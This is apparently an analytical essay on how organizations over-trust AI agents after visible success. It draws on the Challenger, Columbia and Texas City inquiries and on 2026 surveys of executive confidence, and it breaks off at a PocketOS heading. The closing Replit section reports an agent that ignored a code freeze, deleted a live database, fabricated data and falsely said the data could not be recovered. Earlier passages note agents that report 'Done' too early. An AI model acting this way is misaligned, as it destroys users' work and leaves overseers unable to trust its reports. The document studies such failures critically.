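An organization that trusts a run of passed tests too much will find it harder to change its mind than a single reviewer would, because the belief may by then be built into its records and approval rules. The best evidence of how this happens comes from spaceflight and heavy industry, where major accidents led to public inquiries that examined years of internal documents.

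### From an event to a label

Sensemaking is how people in an organization agree on what events mean. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005), in *Organizing and the process of sensemaking*, describe it as putting circumstances into words that people can then act on. The wording matters because most people in a large organization never see a given event themselves and know it only from how their colleagues describe it.

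Suppose an agent's change to a billing system charges 200 customers twice, and a nightly account check finds and refunds the duplicates. One company files this as "caught by controls" and another as "agent charged customers twice". Both labels are accurate, but the first company closes the ticket, while the second makes somebody explain why the tests passed. Six months later, managers at both companies look up the records to decide whether agents can change the billing system without review. Managers at the first company find a history of working safeguards, and those at the second find a history of billing errors.

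After two aircraft nearly collide, some organizations classify the event as a kind of failure that shows how close they came to disaster. Others classify it as proof that they can avoid disaster, so they have less reason to look for what went wrong. Individuals in the near-miss experiments split in much the same way, but an organization's label also reaches people who never knew the details and so can't reconsider them.

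People then interpret later events in light of the label. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, explain that expectations guide what people look for, which makes the expectations easier to confirm. People also tend to attribute their own group's successes to its qualities and its failures to circumstances. A team that considers its agents safe may therefore credit the agents for a month without incidents but blame an outage on an unusual week.

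However, a summary of the 2005 paper, also titled *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, cautions that sensemaking is better at explaining events afterward than at predicting them. The theory is most convincing when documents show that people changed their labels before anyone knew the outcome.

### Challenger

NASA left such documents. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but all 24 previous shuttle missions had returned safely.

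The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions behind those flights and coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When some appeared, they analyzed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. From then on they judged new damage against damage they had already accepted, so they accepted a little more each time.

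Most of the warnings did not look alarming at the time. After finding damage, engineers would correct the apparent cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint, and several flights without damage would then suggest that the fix had worked. The worst damage up to that point occurred on a launch in January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights, but nobody had data linking the damage to temperature, and such cold seemed unlikely to return. By the middle of that year, the rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had predicted that a recent change in how they positioned the rings would increase erosion, so they took the erosion as a sign that they understood the joint.

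NASA also changed its formal labels for the joint. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA had placed the joint in its most serious category of parts but later moved it to a lower category for parts with a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, NASA closed the problem in its tracking system.

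Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake and not misconduct, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The managers followed every launch rule, and the engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves recommended earlier flights with damaged O-rings. If the managers had believed the cold was dangerous, they could have waited for that afternoon's launch window, when the forecast was between 40 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. If Vaughan is right, a company could also come to trust its AI agents too much while everyone follows the review policy.

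Past success was only part of the cause of the Challenger disaster. Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, object to explanations that rest on normalization of deviance alone. Vaughan's own account also includes pressure from Congress to fly often and a culture that demanded numerical proof from engineers who had only a well-founded worry.

### What 24 safe flights could show

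In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches.

The safe flights did little to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and nearly 100% if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.27, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. By the Board's count, the shuttles flew 113 missions up to and including the second accident, a loss rate of about 1 in 57, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate.

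Better evidence was available from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

The damaged rings were also informative, but officials found them reassuring. Hot gas had eroded one ring by a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

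The contrast between engineers and managers was less clear for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at the company that built them estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers estimated it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Technical people close to a system may also disagree widely about its risk, and those who built it may be more optimistic.

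Success can also change the system. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that after repeated successes, engineers and managers keep fine-tuning, which makes success less likely, until something serious fails. Suppose a company starts with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in each release. After every hundred clean releases, it relaxes its checks and the risk doubles. It has about a 50% chance of getting through 300 releases without a serious failure. It then relaxes its checks again, so the next release carries eight times the original risk. The company's record looks better than ever, but it built that record with stricter checks than it now uses.

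### How caveats disappear on the way up

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven crew members died. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to see this as a maintenance problem. NASA used a reassuring label, "in-family", for faults that engineers had already seen and accepted.

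While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how their doubts failed to reach the senior team. The engineers wanted better pictures of the wing, but managers asked them to show a "mandatory need" without explaining what would qualify. Discouraged, the engineers left the slide about pictures out of their presentation. They described their computer analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who heard it thought it was rigorous. He then gave the senior team a short spoken summary that left out the remaining uncertainties.

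The Board found the same pattern in the reviews before each launch. As reports moved up, people cut detail to be brief and removed disagreement to reach a consensus. The reviews had four levels, so if each level had kept 70% of the caveats it received, only 24% would have reached the top. Caveats can be lost this way without anyone hiding them. Vaughan's *System Effects* calls this "structural secrecy": senior people knew about the foam and the eroded rings, but relied on others to tell them how serious the problems were.

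A software company has similar levels. An agent might report that all tests passed except the refund tests, which it could not run. The engineer writes "tests pass, refunds to follow" in the pull request, the team leader's weekly note lists the feature as finished, and the delivery dashboard counts one more merged change. Each later statement is shorter and more confident than the agent's report, and in other cases the report itself may already overstate the agent's success.

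Settled beliefs also changed what the engineers had to prove. Before a launch, NASA normally required proof that it was safe to fly. The engineers who feared the cold in 1986 and those who feared the foam in 2003 instead had to prove that it was unsafe. The 2003 engineers needed the missing pictures to do so. A security engineer would face the same difficulty if her company let agents merge changes by default and required her to find an actual flaw before it restored review.

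### Texas City

NASA's staff saw the warning signs and came to accept them, whereas a good figure that measured a different danger reassured BP's managers. On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, on the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents.

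The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can release dangerous materials or cause explosions. Before the accident, BP had judged process safety at its US refineries mainly by injury rates. BP took the improvement in these rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

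The improvement in the injury rate was real, and the panel thought BP managed personal safety fairly well. But clearing walkways and enforcing seat belts lower that rate whether or not the alarms on a tank work, so the improvement may have been almost no evidence of good process safety (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries.

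The panel's task did not include finding the cause of the explosion, so its report can't show that better measures of safety would have prevented it. The panel also observed that other companies relied on injury rates in the same way. After its own investigation, the Chemical Safety Board called on BP's executives to adopt new safety indicators.

Both histories have parallels in work with AI agents. Normalization of deviance requires a warning sign that people notice and get used to, as when an agent keeps reporting "Done" too early and its users eventually stop minding. If an invoice page exposes other customers' records and nobody has noticed, Texas City is the closer parallel, because passed tests can reassure people as low injury rates did there.

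### Superstitious learning

Organizations can also learn a false lesson from a real success. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel sure they have learned from experience but are wrong about which actions led to which results. Suppose a company adds "pay close attention to security" to its agents' instructions, and the next quarter passes without a security incident. The instruction seems to work, although most earlier quarters had no incidents either. Few managers would want to be responsible for removing it, so the company may never find out whether it has any effect.

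*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of US bank mergers, found that a merger tended to do worse when managers thought their earlier acquisitions had succeeded. The relationship grew stronger as managers gained experience, and was weaker at banks that had systematically written down what they had learned. This is a correlation, and successful managers may simply have attempted harder mergers next.

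According to the study, superstitious learning is more likely with mergers because they are rare and their results are hard to judge. Agents change code often, and many of the failures show up within minutes, so engineers should learn fairly accurately which changes crash a service. They are more likely to develop superstitions about security or maintainability, where results come late and have many possible causes.

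### What rewards do to unmeasured work

A company that believes in a figure may start to reward it, and this can reduce the qualities it doesn't measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, an engineer divides effort between shipping features, which the company counts, and checking security, which it doesn't. Let x be the effort on features and y the effort on security. The engineer gets satisfaction m from each unit of either and a bonus b from each unit of x. The cost of effort is x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy, where k measures how much more of one task makes the other more tiring. When both efforts are positive, the engineer's best choices are:

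x = [m(1 − k) + b] / (1 − k²)

y = [m(1 − k) − kb] / (1 − k²)

With m = 6 and k = 0.5, the results are:

| Bonus (b) | Effort on features (x) | Effort on security (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

The engineer would be working harder overall, and a dashboard would show three times as much feature work, but they would have stopped checking security. In the simple model of Goodhart's law, a higher score still predicted somewhat higher quality, whereas here raising the reward increases the score and lowers the hidden quality.

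The result depends on k. If the tasks don't compete (k = 0), the bonus doesn't change security work. If doing one task makes the other easier (k below zero), the bonus improves security too. For an engineer with fixed hours, k is probably positive. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed salary with no bonus is best when effort on one task fully substitutes for effort on the other and the unmeasured task is essential. They also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people.

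The model describes the people around an AI agent better than it describes the agent. If a company promotes engineers for the number of agent-written changes they merge, the engineers have a reason to spend less time reading each change, even if they don't trust the agent. Less review would then reflect the reward system rather than misplaced trust.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

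NASA had only 24 results to learn from before Challenger, while a large software company can get thousands in a week and undo most bad changes. Honeycomb usually reverses its bad changes in less than an hour, so it can reasonably accept risks that would be reckless with a crew on board. Letting agents try things and correcting the failures is a sensible way to learn when failures are obvious and do little harm.

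But the same speed lets a company build an impressive record before slow problems appear, such as code that is hard to maintain. Some harm is also permanent, since withdrawing code that leaked customers' data does not undo the leak.

The most important difference may be that companies replace their models every few months. People tend to say "our agents are reliable", and they can keep believing it after the model that performed well has been replaced. The shuttle program had a similar problem at the start. *The Challenger Accident*, from a history of the NASA center responsible for the boosters, suggests that early confidence in the booster joint may have come partly from the good record of the Titan, an older rocket, and that engineers ran fewer tests as a result.

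Replacing a model can also correct mistakes. A company that gave up on agents after a bad experience in 2025 is judging them by systems that few people still use. And if every new model starts with fresh tests and narrow permissions, people don't have years to get used to any one model's faults. Replacement can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the company treats a new model as a new system or as a routine upgrade.

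Accident histories are also a biased sample, because inquiries study organizations that had disasters and seldom those that accepted a recurring fault and were right to. Feynman described engineers who stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures and counted only broken ones, but he conceded that their reasoning might be sound. NASA also halted flights, sometimes for months, over faults it considered dangerous. The histories show how a run of successes can produce a false belief, but not how often it does. Some early evidence on agents suggests the opposite pattern, since the public projects that accept agent-written changes became less likely over time to merge all of them without review.

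### Can an organization stay wary?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations replied that some aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear plants run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Their staff look for small failures, report them, and let whoever knows most decide in an emergency.

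The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories and thought neither entirely fit the accident. The theories are hard to test against each other because a disaster at a careful organization supports Perrow, but a long period without one may reflect either good management or luck. Researchers also tended to choose high-reliability organizations for their good records. A good record, whether an organization's or an agent's, is stronger evidence of reliability when people have looked hard for failures.

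Perrow's two conditions are useful for thinking about agents because a company can change both. Stripe's isolated machines and Honeycomb's switches for turning off single features loosen the coupling, so a mistake is less likely to spread. The coupling becomes tighter when agents merge changes across thousands of services or respond to one another's output without a pause.

NASA's experience after Challenger suggests that wariness is hard to maintain. The agency hired more safety staff and gave them higher status, but UT News' *On Challenger anniversary we need to remember lessons* (2016) describes how the lessons faded as deadlines became more important again. Budget cuts reduced the safety workforce, and the safety offices still got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to oversee. In 1999, an independent team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to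 justify more risk. By 2003 there had been 87 missions without a major accident, and the Board found that the reforms themselves had given people at NASA a reason to believe they understood the foam problem.

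## Do executives trust AI agents more than the people who work with them?

At NASA, warnings lost their caveats on the way up to senior managers. If reports about AI agents lose their caveats too, executives should be more confident in agents than the people below them are. A large 2026 survey found such a gap. Other surveys found executives who were wary of agents and knew a good deal about the agents' failures.

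### Confidence by rank

In January 2026, Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 people responsible for AI strategy in customer communications at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch asked how confident they were that their organization was ready to "deploy AI agents that autonomously communicate with customers at scale". According to Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 60% of C-suite leaders (chief executives and others at the top) were "very confident", compared with 49% of vice-presidents and 43% of directors and managers.

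The breakdown in Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026) implies that about 840 C-suite leaders and 1,000 directors and managers took part. With random samples of that size, the margin of error on the 17-point gap would be about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Sinch says the pattern holds across industries, regions and company sizes.

Sinch's explanation is that people are more confident the further they are from the consequences of failure. Some of its results fit this. Only 38% of chief information security officers, who have to explain a leak of customer data, were very confident. In healthcare, 36% of C-suite leaders said their safeguards were fully mature, but only 18% of the directors and managers who build those safeguards agreed.

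Another of its results does not fit. Leaders in IT, engineering, security and data were more likely than business leaders to report that they had shut down or rolled back a live agent (78% against 69%), yet they were also more likely to be very confident (54% against 43%). They may have seen their teams repair the failures, or they may be judging work they are responsible for too leniently.

The survey also did not include the engineers who build and run agents day to day. Its lowest-ranking respondents were directors and managers, so the 17-point gap is between top and middle management.

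### Similar words, different questions

Four other surveys give a very different impression of how much people trust agents. In Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core*, people involved in technology decisions rated their organization's trust in agents. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) covers chief executives, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers how companies manage AI risks. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is a yearly survey of software developers and other technical workers.

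| Survey | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result | What the sponsor or publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinch | January 2026 | 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and C-suite leaders | Readiness to deploy agents that talk to customers | 43% to 60% very confident, depending on rank | Business messaging |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | July 2025 | 603 members of the magazine's audience | "Your organization's current level of trust in agentic AI" | 6% fully trust agents with core processes | Software for connecting business systems (Workato) |
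| Dataiku | February to March 2026 | 900 chief executives | Confidence in deploying agents at scale | 31%, down from 41% a year earlier | A platform for managing AI |
| McKinsey | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organizations | Practices for managing AI risk | About 30% reach level three of four in controlling agents | Consulting |
| Stack Overflow | 2026 | 14,304 people who answered the trust question | Trust in AI output "as part of your workflow" | 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | Technical knowledge and data for AI systems |

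Dataiku's figure for chief executives is about half of Sinch's for the C-suite, though the two surveys ran only weeks apart. The Harvard Business Review respondents were warier still. Six percent said their organizations fully trusted agents with core processes, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, 39% only with supervised or non-core work, and 8% not at all. But that survey dates from July 2025, and only 9% of the organizations had fully deployed agents, which means many respondents had barely used the agents they were judging.

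The similarity between the 6% of organizations in that survey and the 6.6% of technical workers in Stack Overflow's doesn't show that leaders and developers agree. The figures aren't comparable, because the leaders were describing whether their organization would let an agent run a whole process, such as buying from suppliers, while the developers were describing their own trust in AI's output. Calling the difference between either figure and Sinch's 60% a trust gap would be just as misleading.

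In Stack Overflow's survey, 48% of respondents, the largest group, said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its output, which suggests that their trust doesn't extend to qualities they can't check. Another 12% did not trust AI for most work tasks. In DORA's 2025 survey, 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code.

Stack Overflow used different questions to measure trust in AI in 2025 and 2026, so its figures can't show how much trust has changed. It reports that 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The earlier survey, described in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), measured trust in AI's accuracy, while the 87% includes everyone who chose one of four answers in 2026, three of them heavily qualified. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could, without changing their mind,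 say in 2026 that they trust it when they can easily verify it. Trust may well have risen, since the tools are much better. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

Regular use does not seem to make developers dislike AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users view AI at least somewhat favorably, compared with 62% of all respondents. People who like AI probably use it more, which would produce the same pattern. Developers use AI mainly to write and debug code. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, so most have little experience of how agents behave in those systems.

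### Leaders who know about the failures

Many senior engineering leaders report harm linked to AI coding tools, which suggests that executives don't see only successes. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 such leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools (*Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, InfoQ, 2026).

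The 81% is the share of organizations that had at least one incident, which is weak evidence of how often AI code fails. If a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, the probability of at least one incident is 1 − (599/600)^1000, or about 81%. A leader who knows of an incident could therefore still be right to trust the next change.

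Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) covers 500 American engineers and engineering leaders and reports a similar figure. But only about 8% of the organizations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI-related incident. McKinsey's respondents worked in AI governance, risk management or investment across many industries, while Undo chose companies with complex, critical software. McKinsey's respondents may also have counted only incidents serious enough to reach them. Because the estimates differ tenfold, anyone quoting one should also say who answered and what counted as an incident.

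People who know about failures don't necessarily check more. In a survey by New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools, 82% of technology leaders had experienced a production failure linked to AI-generated code in the past six months. IT Brief UK reports that nearly 62% said their teams often trusted such code enough to release it without checking every line. Most rated AI-generated code above human code at review, according to New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), but 78% reported more incidents after it shipped. The ratings could be right despite the added incidents if these companies are also releasing much more code.

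Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* describes developers who are growing more confident in AI code and also checking it more closely. If that is typical, greater trust does not always lead to less checking.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, also found leaders dealing with AI's problems directly. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. This is evidence against the idea that leaders see only dashboards, although engineering leaders are closer to the code than a finance chief or a chief executive.

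### "By 68%"

Dayanand wrote in the Gulf News report *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* that top executives overestimate the accuracy of their agents "by 68%". This figure seems to measure executives' misplaced trust directly, which would mean someone had compared their estimates with the agents' true accuracy.

The 68% figure comes from a poll of 812 data leaders at large companies, which The Harris Poll conducted for Dataiku in August 2025. Dataiku (2025) reported that 68% of them believed executives overestimated AI's accuracy. The poll didn't measure the size of any overestimate. Virtualization Review (2025) described the result correctly. Gulf News also mistook a share of respondents for the size of an error. It wrote that executives underestimated "production timelines by 73%", when 73% of data leaders thought executives underestimated the difficulty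 of making AI reliable.

The correct figure is still some evidence of a gap, since data leaders often hear what executives expect. But it reflects one group's opinion of another, and some of the data leaders held C-suite titles. They also had reasons to stress the difficulties, because 56% said they were the most likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI, while 46% said they were the most likely to be credited with gains. Despite their own doubts, only 19% always required agents to show their work before approving it.

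In Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 63% of respondents felt that their top leaders did not understand the challenges developers face, up from 44% a year earlier. These figures measure respondents' perceptions, and what leaders actually know may not have changed.

### What the answers leave open

Sinch asked about readiness, which is different from reliability. A company can be ready to deploy an agent that makes frequent mistakes if it catches them quickly and can switch the agent off. Another may have an excellent agent but no plan for when it fails. Sinch blurred this distinction in the headline of a July press release, where it presented confidence in readiness as confidence that AI programs "are succeeding" (Sinch, 2026).

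None of these surveys checked people's confidence against their agents' actual work, so they can't show whose trust better matches the agents' performance. Feynman could compare NASA's estimates with the record of earlier rockets. Sinch's survey has no comparable record for agents, so the directors and managers may be too pessimistic, the executives may be too optimistic, or both groups may be wrong in the same direction.

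Sinch's closest substitute for a measure of reliability is the rollback rate, which was the same for confident and less confident leaders. If confidence tracked reliability, the confident leaders should have had fewer rollbacks. But a company that watches its agents closely will notice more problems, so it may have more rollbacks than a careless competitor and still have better grounds for confidence.

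Executives and managers from different companies may also disagree because their agents differ. Sinch's methodology describes individuals from a panel and does not mention matching them by employer, although Sinch sometimes writes as if the groups worked at "the same organizations". Large samples make it less likely that differences between agents explain the whole gap, but they don't rule it out.

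Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they report. Sinch found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, was the best predictor of confidence. *The AI Production Paradox*, Sinch's brochure on its North American results, identifies the problem as "your comms infrastructure". In a foreword to the Harvard Business Review report, Workato's chief information officer presents the kind of software Workato sells as the foundation of trust. Companies that publish surveys to attract customers have a reason to choose questions and headlines that make their products look necessary. The answers may still be accurate. An independent panel recruited Sinch's respondents, and Sinch says it did not direct the findings.

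McKinsey's report shows how a choice of categories can mislead even when the numbers are accurate. It says that confidence in companies' responses to AI incidents has declined, because almost 60% of affected respondents viewed the response as "satisfactory or negative". The report therefore counts people who found the response satisfactory as evidence of the decline.

None of these surveys tested whether visible success caused anyone's trust, since each records what people believed without varying what they had seen.

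### Why executives might be more confident

Visible success remains a plausible cause. Executives see launches and totals, and some say their trust grows with experience. In the Harvard Business Review report, Michael Collins, who runs a venture capital firm, compares an agent to a junior employee who needs close supervision at first and earns more trust over time. Amplitude, a software company, gave an IT agent seven simple, low-risk tasks that had made up 40% of its support tickets. After the agent succeeded, the company began work on the next seven. Expanding in small steps is sensible, but a count of tickets handled would not show whether the agent had given a user too much access.

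Optimism may instead come with the role. Cautious people may be less likely to become executives, and executives may get used to sounding confident in front of staff and investors. Sinch's healthcare results fit this explanation, since 34% of C-suite leaders expected AI to cut costs by more than half, compared with 12% of directors and managers. These were predictions, so past results can only partly explain them. If role explains the gap, executives should be just as optimistic about projects that don't involve AI, such as a new warehouse.

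Pressure to justify spending could have a similar effect. In Dataiku's 2026 survey, 80% of chief executives said their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed, and 62% said their boards were pressing for measurable results. Dataiku's *71% of CIOs Say They Have Until Mid-2026 to Prove AI Value* reports that 85% of chief information officers expected their pay to depend on AI outcomes. Executives under this pressure have a reason to tell pollsters that AI is going well, and perhaps also a reason to believe it.

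The same survey suggests that pressure can increase reliance on agents without increasing trust in them. Chief executives' confidence in deploying agents at scale fell by ten points in a year, yet 83% still planned to put agents into full production in 2026, so those plans were not a sign of trust.

Executives may also know things that managers don't, such as next year's security budget or how agents are doing in other departments. A question about readiness is partly about plans, which executives make. Stefan Wenzel, a product chief at the software company SAP, argues in Sinch's report that leaders can see past present difficulties because the technology keeps improving. Developers' own accounts have partly supported such optimism. Atlassian (2024) found that leaders considered AI the best way to raise productivity when two thirds of developers had yet to notice significant gains. A year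 later, Atlassian (2025) reported that 68% of developers were saving more than ten hours a week, but the share fell to 26% in 2026. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged their time savings by 39 points, which is a reason to treat all of these figures cautiously.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different responses. Giving executives better reports would do little to close a gap caused by pressure. If the gap exists because executives have better information than managers, the managers would need the reports instead.

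### A study that could separate them

Researchers could ask executives, managers and engineers from the same companies about the same agent. They could ask for numbers instead of confidence ratings, such as how many of the agent's next 100 changes will pass the company's tests, how many will contain a security flaw, and how many of its reports will include a false claim. Comparing the answers would show how far the groups disagree. Specialists would then inspect a random sample of the work to find out which group is closer to the truth.

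To find the cause of any gap, the researchers would also have to vary what people see and how they answer.

| Possible cause | Change or comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible success | Randomly give some executives a report of recent successes and others a report without results | Those who read about the successes expect fewer security flaws |
| Optimism that comes with the role | Ask everyone about a project that does not use AI | Executives are more optimistic about that project too |
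| Pressure to justify spending | Let a random half answer anonymously and pay them for accuracy | Executives in that half give estimates closer to the engineers' |
| Wider information | Give randomly chosen managers the executives' briefing on budgets and planned safeguards | Managers who read it give estimates closer to the executives' |

The payment has to reward honest answers. Suppose someone believes that a change has probability q of containing a flaw, and reports probability p. The researchers deduct an amount proportional to (1 − p)² if there is a flaw and p² if there isn't. The expected deduction is proportional to:

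q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected deduction is smallest when p = q. An executive who privately believes that 20% of changes have flaws can expect a deduction of 0.16 for reporting 20% and about 0.18 for reporting 5%.

About 100 executives in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the success report, assuming their estimates typically vary by about 25 percentage points. Recruiting them would be harder than analyzing the results. Companies willing to let outsiders inspect their code may also have unusually good agents.

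The report of successes should contain only results that are almost unrelated to security, such as passed tests that never try to open another customer's invoice. That way, any large rise in confidence about security would be a mistake.

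## What did organizations believe before their agents caused damage?

Surveys record how much people trust their agents but seldom why. When an agent causes damage, the people involved sometimes publish posts, instructions and logs from before the outcome was known. These could show that a run of good results led someone to check the agent's work less or allow it to do more, but in the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 they rarely do. One user kept working with an agent that he knew broke his rules, partly because he liked its results. In the other cases, the published accounts don't link the damage to earlier success, and much of the blame belongs to ordinary faults in access control and backup.

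### Why success nearly always comes first

Because serious failures are rare, almost any account of damage by an agent can begin with a period in which the agent did well. Suppose one task in 1,000 ends in serious damage. The agent then has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 tasks without serious damage, and a 50% chance of completing about 690. Most companies that suffer damage will therefore have seen plenty of success first, whether or not that success changed how they supervised the agent.

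A dated record of why a company reduced its checks would be much better evidence. Suppose a company stops reviewing its agents' billing changes in March and gives six good months as the reason. In April, an agent makes a change that charges customers twice, an error any reviewer would have caught. Here success led to less checking, which led to harm. If the company had dropped the review because it was short of staff, success would not have caused the harm. Nor would dropping the review have caused it if reviewers would have missed the error anyway.

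Success can also keep a company from tightening its rules after a warning, because the agent is so useful. This effect is harder to document, since no decision appears in the records.

Hindsight makes both patterns look more common than they are. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was and pick out the earlier signs that fit it. An engineer who has just lost a database will remember an odd command from last month and forget twenty others that caused no harm. Records written before the damage are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

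### Replit and the freeze that did not hold

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from typed instructions, and reporting his progress publicly. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) says he had blogged about the service on July 12. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported, and the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

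Lemkin had already complained of the agent's "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of the eighth day he still seemed positive about the tool, because he liked its writing and the way it responded to his ideas. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his July 18 post, in which he described getting up early the day before, "excited to get back @Replit despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, he wrote, they had made the application's core pages much better, and then the agent deleted the database.

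This is the published case that comes closest to showing visible progress outweighing a known fault. Lemkin had watched the agent break freezes and kept using it. His situation resembles that of the NASA engineers who got used to damaged O-rings more than that of a company with an undiscovered hole in its invoice page. The July 18 post is imperfect evidence because he wrote it after the deletion and had a dramatic story to tell, but the complaints that Tom's Hardware quotes don't have this problem.

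Nothing suggests that Lemkin gave the agent wider permissions as it did well. The agent could probably reach live data from the start, since one of Replit's later fixes was to separate databases. Lemkin had even added a restriction, the freeze. His mistake was to rely on an instruction that the agent had repeatedly ignored, when only a technical barrier would have stopped it. The agent's successes may have led him to continue without one, but he also had another reason to continue, because he was running a public experiment and the agent's bad behavior made it more interesting.

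The agent then told him he could not get the data back. He seems to have believed this at first, according to The Stack, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post. Geeks Around Globe's statement that he lost weeks of work is therefore doubtful, especially since he had been using the tool this way for only nine days.

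Agents' admissions of failure were reliable in the *AgentSWE* tests, but here the agent's report was too pessimistic. A user who believed it might have lost data that a few clicks would have restored.

Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company introduced separate databases and made rollback safer. These changes limit the damage an agent can do when it ignores instructions, but they don't make it more likely to follow them.

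### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

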